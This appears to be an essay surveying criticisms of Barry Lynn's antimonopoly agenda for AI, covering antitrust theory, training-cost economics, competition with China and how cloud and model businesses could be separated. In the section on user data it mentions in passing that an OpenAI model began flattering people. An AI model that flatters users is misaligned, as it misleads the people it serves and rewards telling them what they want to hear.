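# Criticisms of Barry Lynn's antimonopoly approach to AI governance

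## What Barry Lynn proposes for AI, and the charge that he blames monopoly for too much

Barry Lynn is an American writer who directs the Open Markets Institute, a non-profit think tank based in Washington and Brussels. The institute works on competition law, the rules that decide when companies may merge, how they may treat rivals and customers, and how far one may dominate a market. Lynn began as a business journalist with an interest in Walmart's hold over its suppliers, and later wrote books on monopoly, including *Cornered* and *Liberty from All Masters*. *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money* (Mullins, 2019) reported that Lynn's team had worked with Elizabeth Warren, then a presidential candidate, and with Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who wanted to break that company up. Since 2023 Lynn and his colleagues have applied the same ideas to artificial intelligence, and they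 want governments to use competition law to restructure and regulate the companies that control it. Critics answer that advanced AI needs very large firms, that break-ups would help China, that AI companies are impractical to split, and that antitrust does not make AI safe. The broadest criticism, that Lynn blames monopoly for too much, concerns his general theory more than his plans for AI.

### Two schools of antitrust

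Antitrust is the American name for competition law. The main federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, dates from 1890, and lawyers still disagree about its purpose.

Mainstream lawyers and economists apply the consumer welfare standard, which asks whether a company's conduct harms consumers through price, output, quality or innovation. Erik Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, gives the usual definition. A buyer's gain from a purchase is the most that the buyer would have paid, less the price:

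consumer surplus = valuation − price

Someone who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10 has a surplus of $5. Consumer welfare is the sum of these surpluses across the market, counting zero for people who do not buy. Hovenkamp, a law professor at Cornell, defends this measure because simpler tests fail. Harm to rivals cannot be the test, since any good new shop takes customers from the old ones. Price alone can also mislead. Uber keeps fares up by setting them for its drivers, but if drivers undercut one another, many would quit and riders would have fewer cars.

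Under this standard, size alone is legal, and a dominant company breaks the law only if it wins or keeps its position by anticompetitive conduct. In *Antitrust Populism*, Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) counts more than 70 Supreme Court statements of consumer-focused goals since the 1911 Standard Oil decision.

Lynn is the best-known founder of the neo-Brandeisian movement, which is named after the judge Louis Brandeis. Its members hold that law should disperse private economic power to protect liberty and democracy as well as to lower prices, a view also known as the antimonopoly approach. According to *Finding Common Ground Antitrust Reformers*, they oppose concentration in itself and want to protect small suppliers, farmers and workers as well as buyers. In *Competition Policy for the Twenty-First Century*, Lynn (2021) told a Senate subcommittee that people will always compete, and that the job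 of political economics is to set the terms of that competition and the power people may hold over each other.

The two schools also tell different histories. Glick and Bush (2023), in *The Chicago School, the Post-Chicago School, and the New Brandeisian School*, describe how Chicago School scholars, from the late 1970s, used basic economics to argue that much of the conduct lawyers had thought anticompetitive was efficient. Washington Monthly's *Resurrecting the Rebel Alliance* (2025) gives the neo-Brandeisian version, in which the change was political and came about when the Reagan administration replaced an old language of liberty with a technocratic language of efficiency, and Democrats followed.

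The dispute crosses party lines. Muris and Nuechterlein, who single out Lynn in an earlier critique of "antitrust populists", point out that progressive economists of the "post-Chicago" school share the commitment to consumer welfare. From the right, Meador argues in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* that corporate size warrants greater scrutiny.

### The institute's account of AI

Lynn, Max von Thun and Karina Montoya applied the antimonopoly approach to AI in *AI in the Public Interest*, which the Open Markets Institute published on November 15, 2023. They argued that a few companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had already positioned themselves to control AI's future by exploiting their monopoly power in older markets.

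A company that wants to build a large AI model needs specialised chips, data, and a great deal of computing power, which it usually rents from a cloud provider. To reach users, it often depends on another company's search engine, app store or office software. *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business* (Price, 2023) summarises the argument that whoever controls the "upstream" infrastructure can spot potential rivals early, suppress them, and steer everything built "downstream". At the launch event, Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that big technology companies own or control most of the necessary resources, from semiconductors to the user interface, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Supply Chain*.

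Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, had described an example a month earlier, in which Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the AI startup Anthropic for a minority stake. Anthropic committed to using Amazon's cloud and chips, and gave Amazon's engineers privileged access to its models. The deal shows how a cloud owner can gain leverage over a developer, but it does not show that Amazon used that leverage to harm anyone, and Anthropic got capital it wanted.

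The harms that Lynn and his co-authors connect to this structure are numerous: misinformation, the decline of journalism, unpaid use of creative work, exploitation of workers and consumers, abuse of smaller businesses, surveillance advertising, online addiction, and the fragility of systems that depend on a few suppliers. They recommend eight immediate actions, several of them aimed at "gatekeepers", meaning companies that others must go through to reach customers:

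- Reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships by which gatekeepers gain control of AI, and block new ones.
- Treat data that large platforms collect while providing essential services as public, with rules on who may use it.
- Enforce copyright against gatekeepers that misuse the work of authors, artists and publishers.
- Examine whether the largest technology companies are a security risk.
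- Write strong rules against deceiving and exploiting workers and contractors online.
- Ban gatekeepers from discriminating between the people and businesses that rely on their essential services.
- Separate cloud computing from the largest gatekeepers and regulate it as a public utility.
- Make the enforcers of competition law and privacy law work closely together.

The cloud proposal is a form of structural separation, a rule that a company owning an essential service may not also compete with the businesses that depend on it. Unwinding past deals would also change who owns what. Most of the other actions regulate conduct without changing ownership.

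Lynn's statements go further than the list. In 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published an AI policy roadmap that included $32 billion of public spending. Lynn responded in Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that "AI as we experience it today is a function of monopoly power." He concluded that the most effective way to protect democracy was to restructure the companies under antimonopoly law, "beginning today". In his October 2024 cover essay for Harper's, which the institute excerpted as *The Antitrust Revolution*, he wrote that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple "have erected a private state over us."

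He explained the phrase in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *From King James to Google*. King James I of England boasted that he could make and unmake his subjects, granting a licence to one and ruining another. Lynn thinks that the platforms hold similar power over those who depend on them, because no law requires them to treat everyone alike. His preferred remedy comes from the Interstate Commerce Act, which was passed three years before the Sherman Act and required railroads to serve all customers on the same terms. Lynn regards this non-discrimination rule as the foundation for break-ups. He also argued that much of the data Google collects properly belongs to the public. Creating safe public access would take years, he said, but a court could bar Google from using the data "tomorrow".

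Near the end of the interview, Lynn said that for every crisis, "somewhere down the chain of causation there's a monopolist", either as the main cause or as a contributor. His critics find this claim the hardest to accept. He also said that with monopolies under control, people could overcome the systems that are destroying the climate "within a few years".

### The charge of a single cause

Jonathan Chait attacked this way of thinking in *The Antitrust Theory of Everything*, which The Atlantic published on May 26, 2026. Chait calls Lynn the intellectual godfather of the neo-Brandeisian movement and says his claim to have started a revolution is more or less correct, but he objects to the theory. He quotes *Liberty from All Masters*, in which Lynn describes monopoly as "the political economic problem of our time" and the cause of "just about every ill in our society today". Lynn has counted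 among these ills inequality, the radical right, racism and homophobia, attacks on reproductive choice, and the collapse of the news media.

Chait worries that anyone who traces all problems to one cause will reject all solutions except one and come to see opponents as corrupt. Lynn gave him some support when he said that the only liberals who still disagree with him are "those who are paid to do so."

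Chait also points to a failed prediction. Some twenty years ago, Lynn warned in Harper's that Walmart and other dominant buyers were slowly freezing the American economy. Walmart later lost market share to Amazon and other competitors without government intervention. Chait's criticism of the forecast is fair, and it is a reason for caution about the claim that today's giants have already positioned themselves to control AI. It is a weaker objection to Lynn's theory, since he considers Amazon a monopolist too.

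Diana Moss, of the Progressive Policy Institute, made a narrower point to Chait, which her employer reproduced in *Moss in The Atlantic* (2026). Moss used to run the American Antitrust Institute, so she is not opposed to enforcement. She said the neo-Brandeisians wrongly treat antitrust "as a broad policy tool for fixing a lot of problems" when it is law enforcement. An enforcer must prove that a company broke a particular law, and the remedy has to fit the violation. A judge who finds that a cloud company illegally excluded a rival can stop the exclusion, but cannot make a chatbot's answers accurate. Moss's objection does not apply to all of the 2023 list, however, because nobody proposes to use an antitrust suit to win its measures on utility regulation, copyright and worker protection.

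The economics writer Noah Smith discussed Chait's article on his blog, Noahpinion, in *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*. Smith had argued for stronger antitrust since the 2010s, when economists were finding higher concentration, higher markups (the gap between price and cost) and lower wages in concentrated labour markets. He now thinks the movement claims far more than this evidence supports. For example, he doubts all three premises that he says the claim about racism requires: that racism has risen recently, that economic factors caused the rise, and that those factors were mainly corporate concentration.

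The economic claims also have problems. Several research teams have found that concentration among employers fell in local labour markets in recent decades, even as national concentration rose. Any social ill caused by workers having too few local employers should therefore have eased. Smith also cites work showing that markups stayed level during the inflation that followed the pandemic, which counts against the popular claim that corporate greed drove it. Economists studying the long-run rise in markups still disagree about how to measure costs and even how to define a market. Smith concludes that the question remains open and that the antimonopoly movement will not tolerate this uncertainty.

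Smith's evidence is good, but much of it concerns people other than Lynn. He had not heard of Lynn before he read Chait, and he concedes that Chait may have picked the most extreme quotations. His policy examples are decisions by Biden administration officials, such as blocking JetBlue's merger with Spirit Airlines. Spirit later went out of business, and 17,000 people lost their jobs.

### Size and political influence

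Erik Hovenkamp tests a different part of the theory, the claim that economic size leads to political power. Zephyr Teachout and Lina Khan, two of Lynn's allies, wrote in 2014 that growing corporate size undercuts self-government because large firms have disproportionate influence on officials. Hovenkamp replies that the movement asserted this for years without evidence.

He relies mainly on a 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, who compared concentration with lobbying across American industries. They found no statistically significant link between an industry's concentration and its total lobbying as a share of revenue. Lobbying was also no more concentrated in industries that were themselves more concentrated. No Big Tech company was among the top twenty lobbyists for 1999 to 2017, although Google ranked among the leaders in four individual years. Trade associations and similar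 groups representing many firms took four of the top five places. The National Association of Realtors, whose members work in an extremely unconcentrated market, ranked second.

Hovenkamp uses the example of realtors to argue that smaller companies would not necessarily have less political power, because they can pool their money and lobby together, and the courts recognise a constitutional right to do so. He would regulate lobbying and donations directly. Breaking up firms for this purpose, he suggests, is like banning every car that can exceed 25 miles an hour in order to stop speeding near a school. Breakups would also destroy the benefits of scale. His example is the pools that license thousands of musicians' work for one fee, which concentrate the market but save everyone from negotiating many separate contracts.

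Hovenkamp acknowledges that there are few studies and that one of them is evidence against his view. In 2024 Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found that mergers lead to more lobbying, with larger effects when the merging firms are larger. Hovenkamp accepts this as support for some causal connection, but notes that it does not show that concentrated industries lobby more overall. Still, the merger study is more relevant to the institute's proposal to block AI deals, because it tracks what happens when companies combine. The other study's ranking of lobbyists stops in 2017, before the present AI industry took shape.

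Lobbying records also cannot measure the power at the center of Lynn's complaint, which is the power to cut a business off from its customers or decide which news people see, because companies can use it without going through a legislature. Hovenkamp agrees that antitrust should do more about platforms that exclude rivals, but he objects to blanket bans. He observes that a rule against platforms selling their own products would stop Nintendo from making Mario games.

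Smith discusses AI briefly. He says that its arrival has made him more worried about corporate power than he was a decade ago, and that he fears the power AI companies might achieve, but he does not assess the institute's proposals. The arguments by Chait, Moss and Hovenkamp described here rest on retail, social media, merger enforcement, lobbying and music licensing, and do not deal with AI.

Their criticism therefore applies less to Lynn's non-discrimination rule for cloud providers, because the case for it assumes only that developers depend on those providers. It applies more to his claims about misinformation and addiction, which assume that a less concentrated industry would produce less of both. That is doubtful, since a small company's model can write propaganda too, and firms that compete harder for attention may make their products more addictive.

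### The replies

The institute has answered Chait twice. In May 2026 it published a short statement, *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"*. In early June it sent a letter to The Atlantic's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg. The magazine declined to publish the letter, and the institute posted it as *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic*, with a subtitle calling antimonopoly "America's System of Liberty". In its introduction to the letter, the institute accuses Chait of misrepresenting much of its work and leaving out essential facts, but it identifies no particular error there.

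The May statement's best answer is to the charge that Lynn does not believe in economics. Chait had reported Lynn's view that most prices are "entirely arbitrary and political in nature", and Smith answered with ordinary evidence of supply and demand, such as fish prices rising when the weather at sea is bad. The institute replied that economists generally agree that government policy helps to shape markets, which is true but much milder than the claim Chait quoted. Lynn had put the position more carefully in The American Prospect (2021), when he told an earlier reviewer that markets are "not mechanisms but political constructs", which Americans used to design for chosen ends. That view does not imply that most prices are arbitrary, and someone who holds it can still expect fish to cost more after a storm.

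The statement makes the single-cause charge harder to answer. It lists families bankrupted by health care and housing costs, children harmed by social media, farmers driven off their land and a starved press, and attributes them all to "concentrated power and greed". Lynn's claim in the Hendrix interview, that a monopolist is at least a contributor to every crisis, is easier to defend. But it is almost impossible to refute, because a long enough chain of causes will link a large company to nearly anything. Such a link is little help in deciding which remedy would work best.

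The institute welcomes debate in the statement but does not withdraw Lynn's remark about paid opponents. It also does not mention The Atlantic's content partnership with OpenAI, which Harper's Magazine had criticised in *Harper’s Magazine, The Atlantic, and Big Tech* (2024) when Lynn's essay appeared. Omitting the partnership was sensible, since it has no bearing on whether Chait is right.

*AI in the Public Interest*, published more than two years before Chait's article, is the better answer to his fear of a single remedy. It calls for copyright enforcement and privacy law alongside competition law. It also advises regulators to rank their goals because resources are limited, and to create new laws and agencies only where strictly necessary. Lynn and his co-authors would not have written this if they believed in only one solution. The paper is harder to reconcile with Lynn's statement six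 months later that AI as we experience it is a function of monopoly power. Neither the May statement nor the introduction to the letter defends that claim.

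## Whether frontier AI and competition with China require very large firms

A critic can accept everything Lynn says about private power and still object that small companies could not build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models cost a great deal to develop and much less to run. If only very large firms can afford to develop them, breaking up those firms could leave Americans with worse or more expensive AI and let China take the lead.

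### What scale saves

The cost side of this objection fits on one line:

average cost per user = F/q + c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that training a model has a fixed cost of $1 billion, running it costs $5 per user, and the market has 100 million users. A single firm serving the whole market would spend $10 per user on training, for a total of $15 per user. If four firms of equal size each trained their own model, each would have 25 million users and spend $40 per user on training, for a total of $45 per user.

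Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more firms. The example qualifies because the four firms together spend $3 billion more than the single firm. A monopolist may keep that saving, so governments have often allowed one firm to run a network and regulated its prices.

The result depends heavily on F. If better methods cut the cost of training sixfold, to about $167 million, the cost per user is about $7 with one firm and $12 with four, so having four firms adds about $5 per user instead of $30. A larger market has a similar effect. With F at $1 billion and a billion users, the cost per user is $6 with one firm and $9 with four.

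Training methods do improve quickly. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months (*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Minnesota Law Review's online companion, 2026). At that rate, costs would fall sixfold in less than two years.

F can rise for companies that want the best model even as it falls for those content to match an old one. A company that becomes six times more efficient can train last year's model for a sixth of the money, but companies that want the lead spend the full $1 billion trying to build something better than their rivals have. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and outside speculation put GPT-5 nearer $1 billion.

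Large firms may also get more out of the same discovery. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A small company could copy the technique and still gain much less from it than a large one.

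### The academic dispute

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think that AI's technology pushes the industry towards concentration. Their 2024 paper, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at between 80 and 95 percent. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and their customers find it hard to leave. Some businesses have said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch.

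Narechania and Sitaraman argue that both the cost of training and user data push the model layer toward concentration. Data from a popular model's users improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. They conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few basic models are likely to emerge for each type of application.

They doubt that antitrust suits can deal with this, because cases take years and address one company's conduct at a time. They prefer rules made in advance, drawn from the law of railroads, telephones and other utilities. These include structural separation, non-discrimination, price regulation, and requirements that rival systems work together. They also favour publicly owned alternatives and user-owned cooperatives.

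Much of this resembles the Open Markets Institute's 2023 programme, which Narechania and Sitaraman cite. But the natural monopoly argument weakens the case for breaking up AI developers. If one firm can serve the market most cheaply, splitting it makes users pay for duplicate training, and the market may concentrate again. Non-discrimination and price rules would suit such a market better than a breakup.

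Goldstein and Salib are replying to Narechania and Sitaraman, not to Lynn. They accept that training is expensive in absolute terms, but argue that its cost should be compared with the size of the market. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Goldstein and Salib compare a $1 billion training run with about $5 billion for running the models and more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025. On those figures, four companies sharing OpenAI's business could each pay for a training run, and together they would spend $9 billion on training and running the models.

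That sum leaves out research, failed experiments and most salaries. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies lose money, and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But a company has to keep making that investment to stay at the frontier, so much of it belongs in F. Their comparison shows that a training run alone does not keep rivals out, but not how many complete research programmes the market can support.

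Goldstein and Salib's better argument concerns companies that follow close behind the leader. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model far better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excluded the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 excludes such costs too, and that others can now build on DeepSeek's work. They compare AI to a railroad industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so the first company to build would soon face a competitor with much lower costs to recover.

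They also think user data matter less than Narechania and Sitaraman suppose. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems more than customers' conversations. Relying too much on users' preferences can do harm, as OpenAI found when one of its models began to flatter people.

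Goldstein and Salib therefore recommend doing nothing about market power in AI models, at least for now. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation can suffer from too much competition as well as too little, because companies need both pressure from rivals and some hope of profit. Frontier developers may earn high profits for a few months before cheaper models catch up, and Goldstein and Salib think this could be close to the best arrangement. They fear that utility regulation would make officials choose a technical path when leading experts disagree about which will work.

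The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It sets aside chips and cloud computing, and agrees that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. It also leaves out what happens when one company owns several of these layers. Its harshest criticism is of regulating the price and quality of a single permitted monopolist, and it says that measures designed to increase competition are consistent with its analysis. Most of this does not count against Lynn's proposal to separate cloud computing from the largest technology companies. It is a stronger objection to the claim that a few firms will inevitably control the models.

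### Needing giants and being competitive

Opponents of intervention often argue both that AI requires very large firms and that the AI market is already competitive. These objections are in tension. If newcomers can catch up cheaply, splitting up a very large firm should not reduce AI capability much. If only very large firms can build good models, the market is harder to enter than the second objection implies, and the case for regulating those firms is stronger.

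The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made arguments about both competition and scale in congressional testimony in 2025. Its summary, *Antitrust and AI*, cites the success of newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of healthy competition, then praises the scale of established companies' investment, including $75 billion planned by Google and $100 billion by Amazon for that year alone. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of early antitrust intervention, relies mainly on the competition argument. Its *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* notes that OpenAI, rather than one of the older technology giants, is the most visible leader in consumer AI, and warns that early enforcement could suppress useful business practices before anyone understands their effects.

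Both views can be true if a few very large firms compete fiercely with one another, which may describe the frontier well. That is a reason to worry about splitting a leading developer in four, but not a reason to let a cloud company charge rival developers more than its own developers.

The OECD also distinguishes between layers of the AI supply chain. It finds that tech giants face some competition in large language models, where prices have fallen and the technical lead has repeatedly changed hands, but still sees real risks to competition across the wider supply chain. In 2024 the European think tank Bruegel warned that if training costs kept growing exponentially, competition policy for AI might need revising to allow more collaboration, including with big technology companies. Evidence from late 2026 helps to test whether costs have kept growing that way.

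On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used no more than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had usually been too high, and that recent gains had come more from better methods than from additional computing power.

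This weakens the assumption that every advance needs a far larger training run, but it does not make frontier development cheap. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one reader pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A final training run also excludes earlier experiments, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company may need the computing budget of a very large firm to discover a method, but much less to use it afterwards.

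The day before, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka had measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Moonshot is a Beijing start-up, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), published when the company released an earlier version of its model in July. Amazon is one of the world's largest companies, yet its open model, Ergo, trailed by almost twice as long as Moonshot's. The comparison is rough because Amazon may not have put its full effort into Ergo. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that size determines who can build a strong model.

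Customers can use these models for serious work. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted in October that the model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on an independent index, against 58 for Opus. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the best open models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue, but warned that every benchmark reflects its era, so the gap may look different on newer tests. Raschka's method shows how quickly a follower catches up once another company has led, but it cannot show how fast the frontier would move if no company could afford to lead.

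With that reservation, the evidence counts against the view that only very large firms can build excellent models. It also counts against the institute's 2023 claim, at least for models, that a few established companies had positioned themselves to control AI's future. Narechania and Sitaraman were also too pessimistic about open models in this respect.

They were right that such models still depend on somebody's computers. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). It responded by releasing the weights so that other organisations could run the model. Competition between models can therefore increase while developers still depend on large data centres, which is where Lynn's non-discrimination rule would apply.

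### The case for keeping American firms large

Chinese progress gives opponents of break-ups another argument. ICLE's *The Missing Rival* criticizes regulators in America, Britain and Europe for studying the relationships among Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a few others while leaving Chinese developers almost entirely out. The omission matters because if American customers can turn to a Chinese model at half the price, an American developer has less power than its share of American sales suggests. This is a good criticism of how regulators define the market for models. By itself, though, it shows only that the market is more competitive than they think, not that American firms must stay large.

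ITIF goes further and warns that China wants to take technological leadership from the United States by winning in AI. The warning reflects a concern about unequal competition, since Chinese firms can draw on subsidies, cheap loans and a protected home market. American predatory pricing law is based on the assumption that a company sells below cost only if it expects to recover the loss later through higher prices, but a company with state support may be willing to lose money indefinitely. Size also matters abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei to sell cloud computing in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and smaller American providers would find it harder to pay for the data centres.

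Defenders of scale can cite AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenues paid for Bell Labs, one of the world's great research centres. After a 1982 settlement broke up the company, callers gained cheaper long-distance service and a wider choice of equipment, but Bell Labs shrank and lost its lead.

### The replies

Sitaraman (2020) answered the China argument before ChatGPT existed. *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* argues against relying on national champions, which are large domestic firms that government protects so that they can compete with foreign rivals. It also gives a less flattering account of Bell Labs, whose inventors developed recording devices in the 1930s that could have led to answering machines. AT&T's managers blocked the devices because they feared people would use the telephone less.

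His main historical evidence is a comparison of Japan and the United States that he takes from the law professor Tim Wu. In the 1980s Japan supported its electronics champions, including NEC, Panasonic and Toshiba. The American government had pursued IBM in an antitrust case for more than a decade, which made the company cautious and left room for Microsoft, Apple and others. The example supports vigorous enforcement, but it is weaker evidence for break-ups, because the government never split IBM. AT&T and IBM are also only two cases, and much else was changing at the time of each.

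Sitaraman also disputes that large technology companies are simply on America's side. He points out that Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple made its phones in China. He argues that a few giants with much to lose in China give Beijing leverage over the United States, whereas if there were many smaller companies, some would probably stay out of China. He concedes that, in theory, small firms with thin margins might need Chinese customers more. His examples date from 2020 or earlier, so they don't establish how exposed today's AI developers are to pressure from Beijing.

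Lynn also considers whether smaller firms could afford to develop technologies as demanding as AI. He argues that the companies left after a break-up would still be enormous, and that government should pay for more research. He also suggests a public store of data for developers to share. This would do more to reduce the cost of data than the cost of compute, which is now the larger expense.

In March 2025, the Open Markets Institute responded to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) objected that the government was equating innovation with protecting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. The institute repeated its 2023 call to regulate cloud computing as a utility, and said companies that break antitrust law should have to sell conflicting businesses, especially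 cloud. It also wanted public investment in open-source AI and in computing capacity for start-ups and universities, through government supercomputers or networks of smaller facilities.

Public computing is the institute's most direct answer to the scale objection, because it would lower the costs a new developer must cover alone. But the submission gives no budget, and the ITIF figures show how much private companies were already spending. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public project could win an all-out race at the frontier without matching that spending, although they would support a public project with a goal that private firms neglect. The institute also says research shows that dominant companies are less innovative than start-ups, but it cites none and does not compare American companies with Chinese ones.

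*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supports part of the antimonopoly position. It warns that leaving powerful incumbents alone could stifle American innovation and put the country at a long-term disadvantage against China, and it recommends more competition among providers of compute.

### What strong Chinese models show

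Both sides can cite Kimi as evidence. Defenders of large American firms can argue that a 93-day lead is too short to risk the disruption of a break-up, while Lynn's allies can respond that a start-up nearly caught those firms even though the United States had not broken them up.

The second argument assumes that the American government has been protecting these companies, which is only partly true. The government left them intact, but it also sued Google and Meta. American developers still lead, so it is too strong to say that any protection they had "failed".

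China's own industry does not fit the national champion model well either. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on military and foreign affairs, attributes China's rise in AI as much to market forces as to state direction. Chinese developers fight price wars that destroy their margins, and provincial governments finance rival companies. MLex's *China urged to fast-track AI antitrust guidelines as competition risks mount* (2026) reports that Wu Zhenguo, a former Chinese antitrust chief, wants guidelines against monopoly in AI. This evidence supports Sitaraman's belief that fierce competition at home produces strong companies. It supports Lynn less clearly, because public money pays for some of that competition and Chinese developers have been following a frontier that well-funded American companies set.

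Strong Chinese models are therefore not evidence that American firms need protection from antitrust law, though they do make a badly designed break-up more damaging. Dividing a leading developer's researchers and computers among several new companies could erase a three-month lead. The China argument has little force against requiring a cloud company to serve all developers on equal terms, because the same chips would stay in the same data centres.

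## Whether AI companies can be split up in practice

Much of what the Open Markets Institute wants would require splitting up AI companies, which a duty to serve everyone on equal terms would not. Somebody would have to decide which parts of an AI company belong together, and then get a court or a legislature to order the split.

### What the institute would separate

People use the word "break-up" for two different remedies. In a full break-up, a company sells one of its businesses or turns it into an independent firm. A line-of-business ban, such as structural separation, forbids a company that owns one business from running another. For a company that already runs both, the ban has the same effect as a break-up, but it also stops anyone from recombining the two.

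The institute has asked for both, as well as for non-discrimination rules, and it has drawn the lines in different places:

- Its 2023 report, in the summary by Tech Policy Press, would stop any company from controlling both cloud computing and the applications that depend on it.
- *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, commissioned, proposes separating cloud computing from AI services, AI models from operating systems, and chips from cloud computing.
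- The brief *AI and Market Concentration*, by von Thun, Radsch and Nie, calls for divestitures to break up monopolists, and for AI models from different developers to work with one another.
- Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* would make the dominant technology companies sell their cloud businesses, which would then operate independently. According to The Nation (2025), equal access and rate regulation would come first and the sales second.
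- Open Markets Institute's *Right of Way* (2026), published in November, calls for breaking up Waymo, the robotaxi company, and Google Maps. Both belong to Google's parent, Alphabet.

The institute's proposed breakups would separate the layers of the industry from one another without dividing any one developer's researchers among several successor companies.

Products already no longer fit the divisions drawn in 2024. The institute's other November report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), concerns AI agents, which can shop, book travel and send messages for their users. Colville (2026) introduces the report's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* and lists 29 products that Google owns alongside its Gemini assistant, only four of which are browsers or operating systems. An order separating Gemini from Android would therefore leave it attached to Gmail,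 Calendar, Maps and YouTube. Colville also accepts that the danger is lower when users can easily change agents, which suggests that a right to take their data to a rival might solve much of the problem without a sale.

### Separating the cloud from the models

Google is the most complicated case because it owns every layer. It designs its own AI chips, rents them out through Google Cloud, uses them to develop Gemini, and offers it to the public through Search, Chrome and Android.

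An order to separate Google's cloud business would have to assign each data centre and network to one side or divide it, because Google runs its own products on the same infrastructure that it rents to customers. If the new cloud company took all of it, Google would become one of its largest customers. Under the 2024 plan, Google's chip designers could not join the cloud company, but if they stayed with Google, every developer renting Google's chips would still depend on a rival. They would probably need a company of their own. Separating models from operating systems would then force Google to give up either Gemini or Android. Together, these separations would split Alphabet into four companies, even without separating Waymo.

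Structural separation is meant to remove a conflict of interest. In *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), the Vanderbilt researcher Asad Ramzanali, who also wants separation, writes that cloud owners supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the companies that rent from them.

A non-discrimination rule may not be enough. Suppose a unit of computing costs Google $100 to provide and outside developers pay $130 for it, while Gemini's developers in effect get it for $100. A regulator can make Google charge Gemini's developers $130 too, but the extra $30 only moves from one part of Alphabet to another, so Alphabet still spends $100. After a separation, the $30 would go to a different company, and Gemini would face the same costs as its competitors.

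That $30 is also a saving that separation would eliminate. Gemini would cost more to develop, and other customers would pay no less for computing unless the new cloud company cut its prices. Engineers who now design chips, data centres and models together would have to coordinate through contracts between separate companies. A non-discrimination rule would avoid these losses. It would work better for access than for price, because a regulator can check whether outside developers wait longer for scarce chips than Google's own developers do.

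When a cloud provider owns part of an AI lab that rents its computing, the hard question in a breakup is who gets the shares. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of it, and develops competing models. A separation would move the computing business into a company with no models of its own. If that company also took the Anthropic shares, it would still have a reason to favour Anthropic over other customers. If Amazon's retail business kept the shares, Anthropic's investor and supplier would be different companies, and Anthropic would keep the money Amazon invested. This looks like the least disruptive solution, but it conflicts with the Open Markets Institute's 2023 call to reverse such investments.

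### Who would pay for training

Von Thun and Hanley write that independent AI startups can hardly survive without an outside sponsor. By their count in October 2024, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had put $6 billion into Anthropic. They present this dependence as a harm to competition, but if a breakup ended these investments, somebody would have to replace the money.

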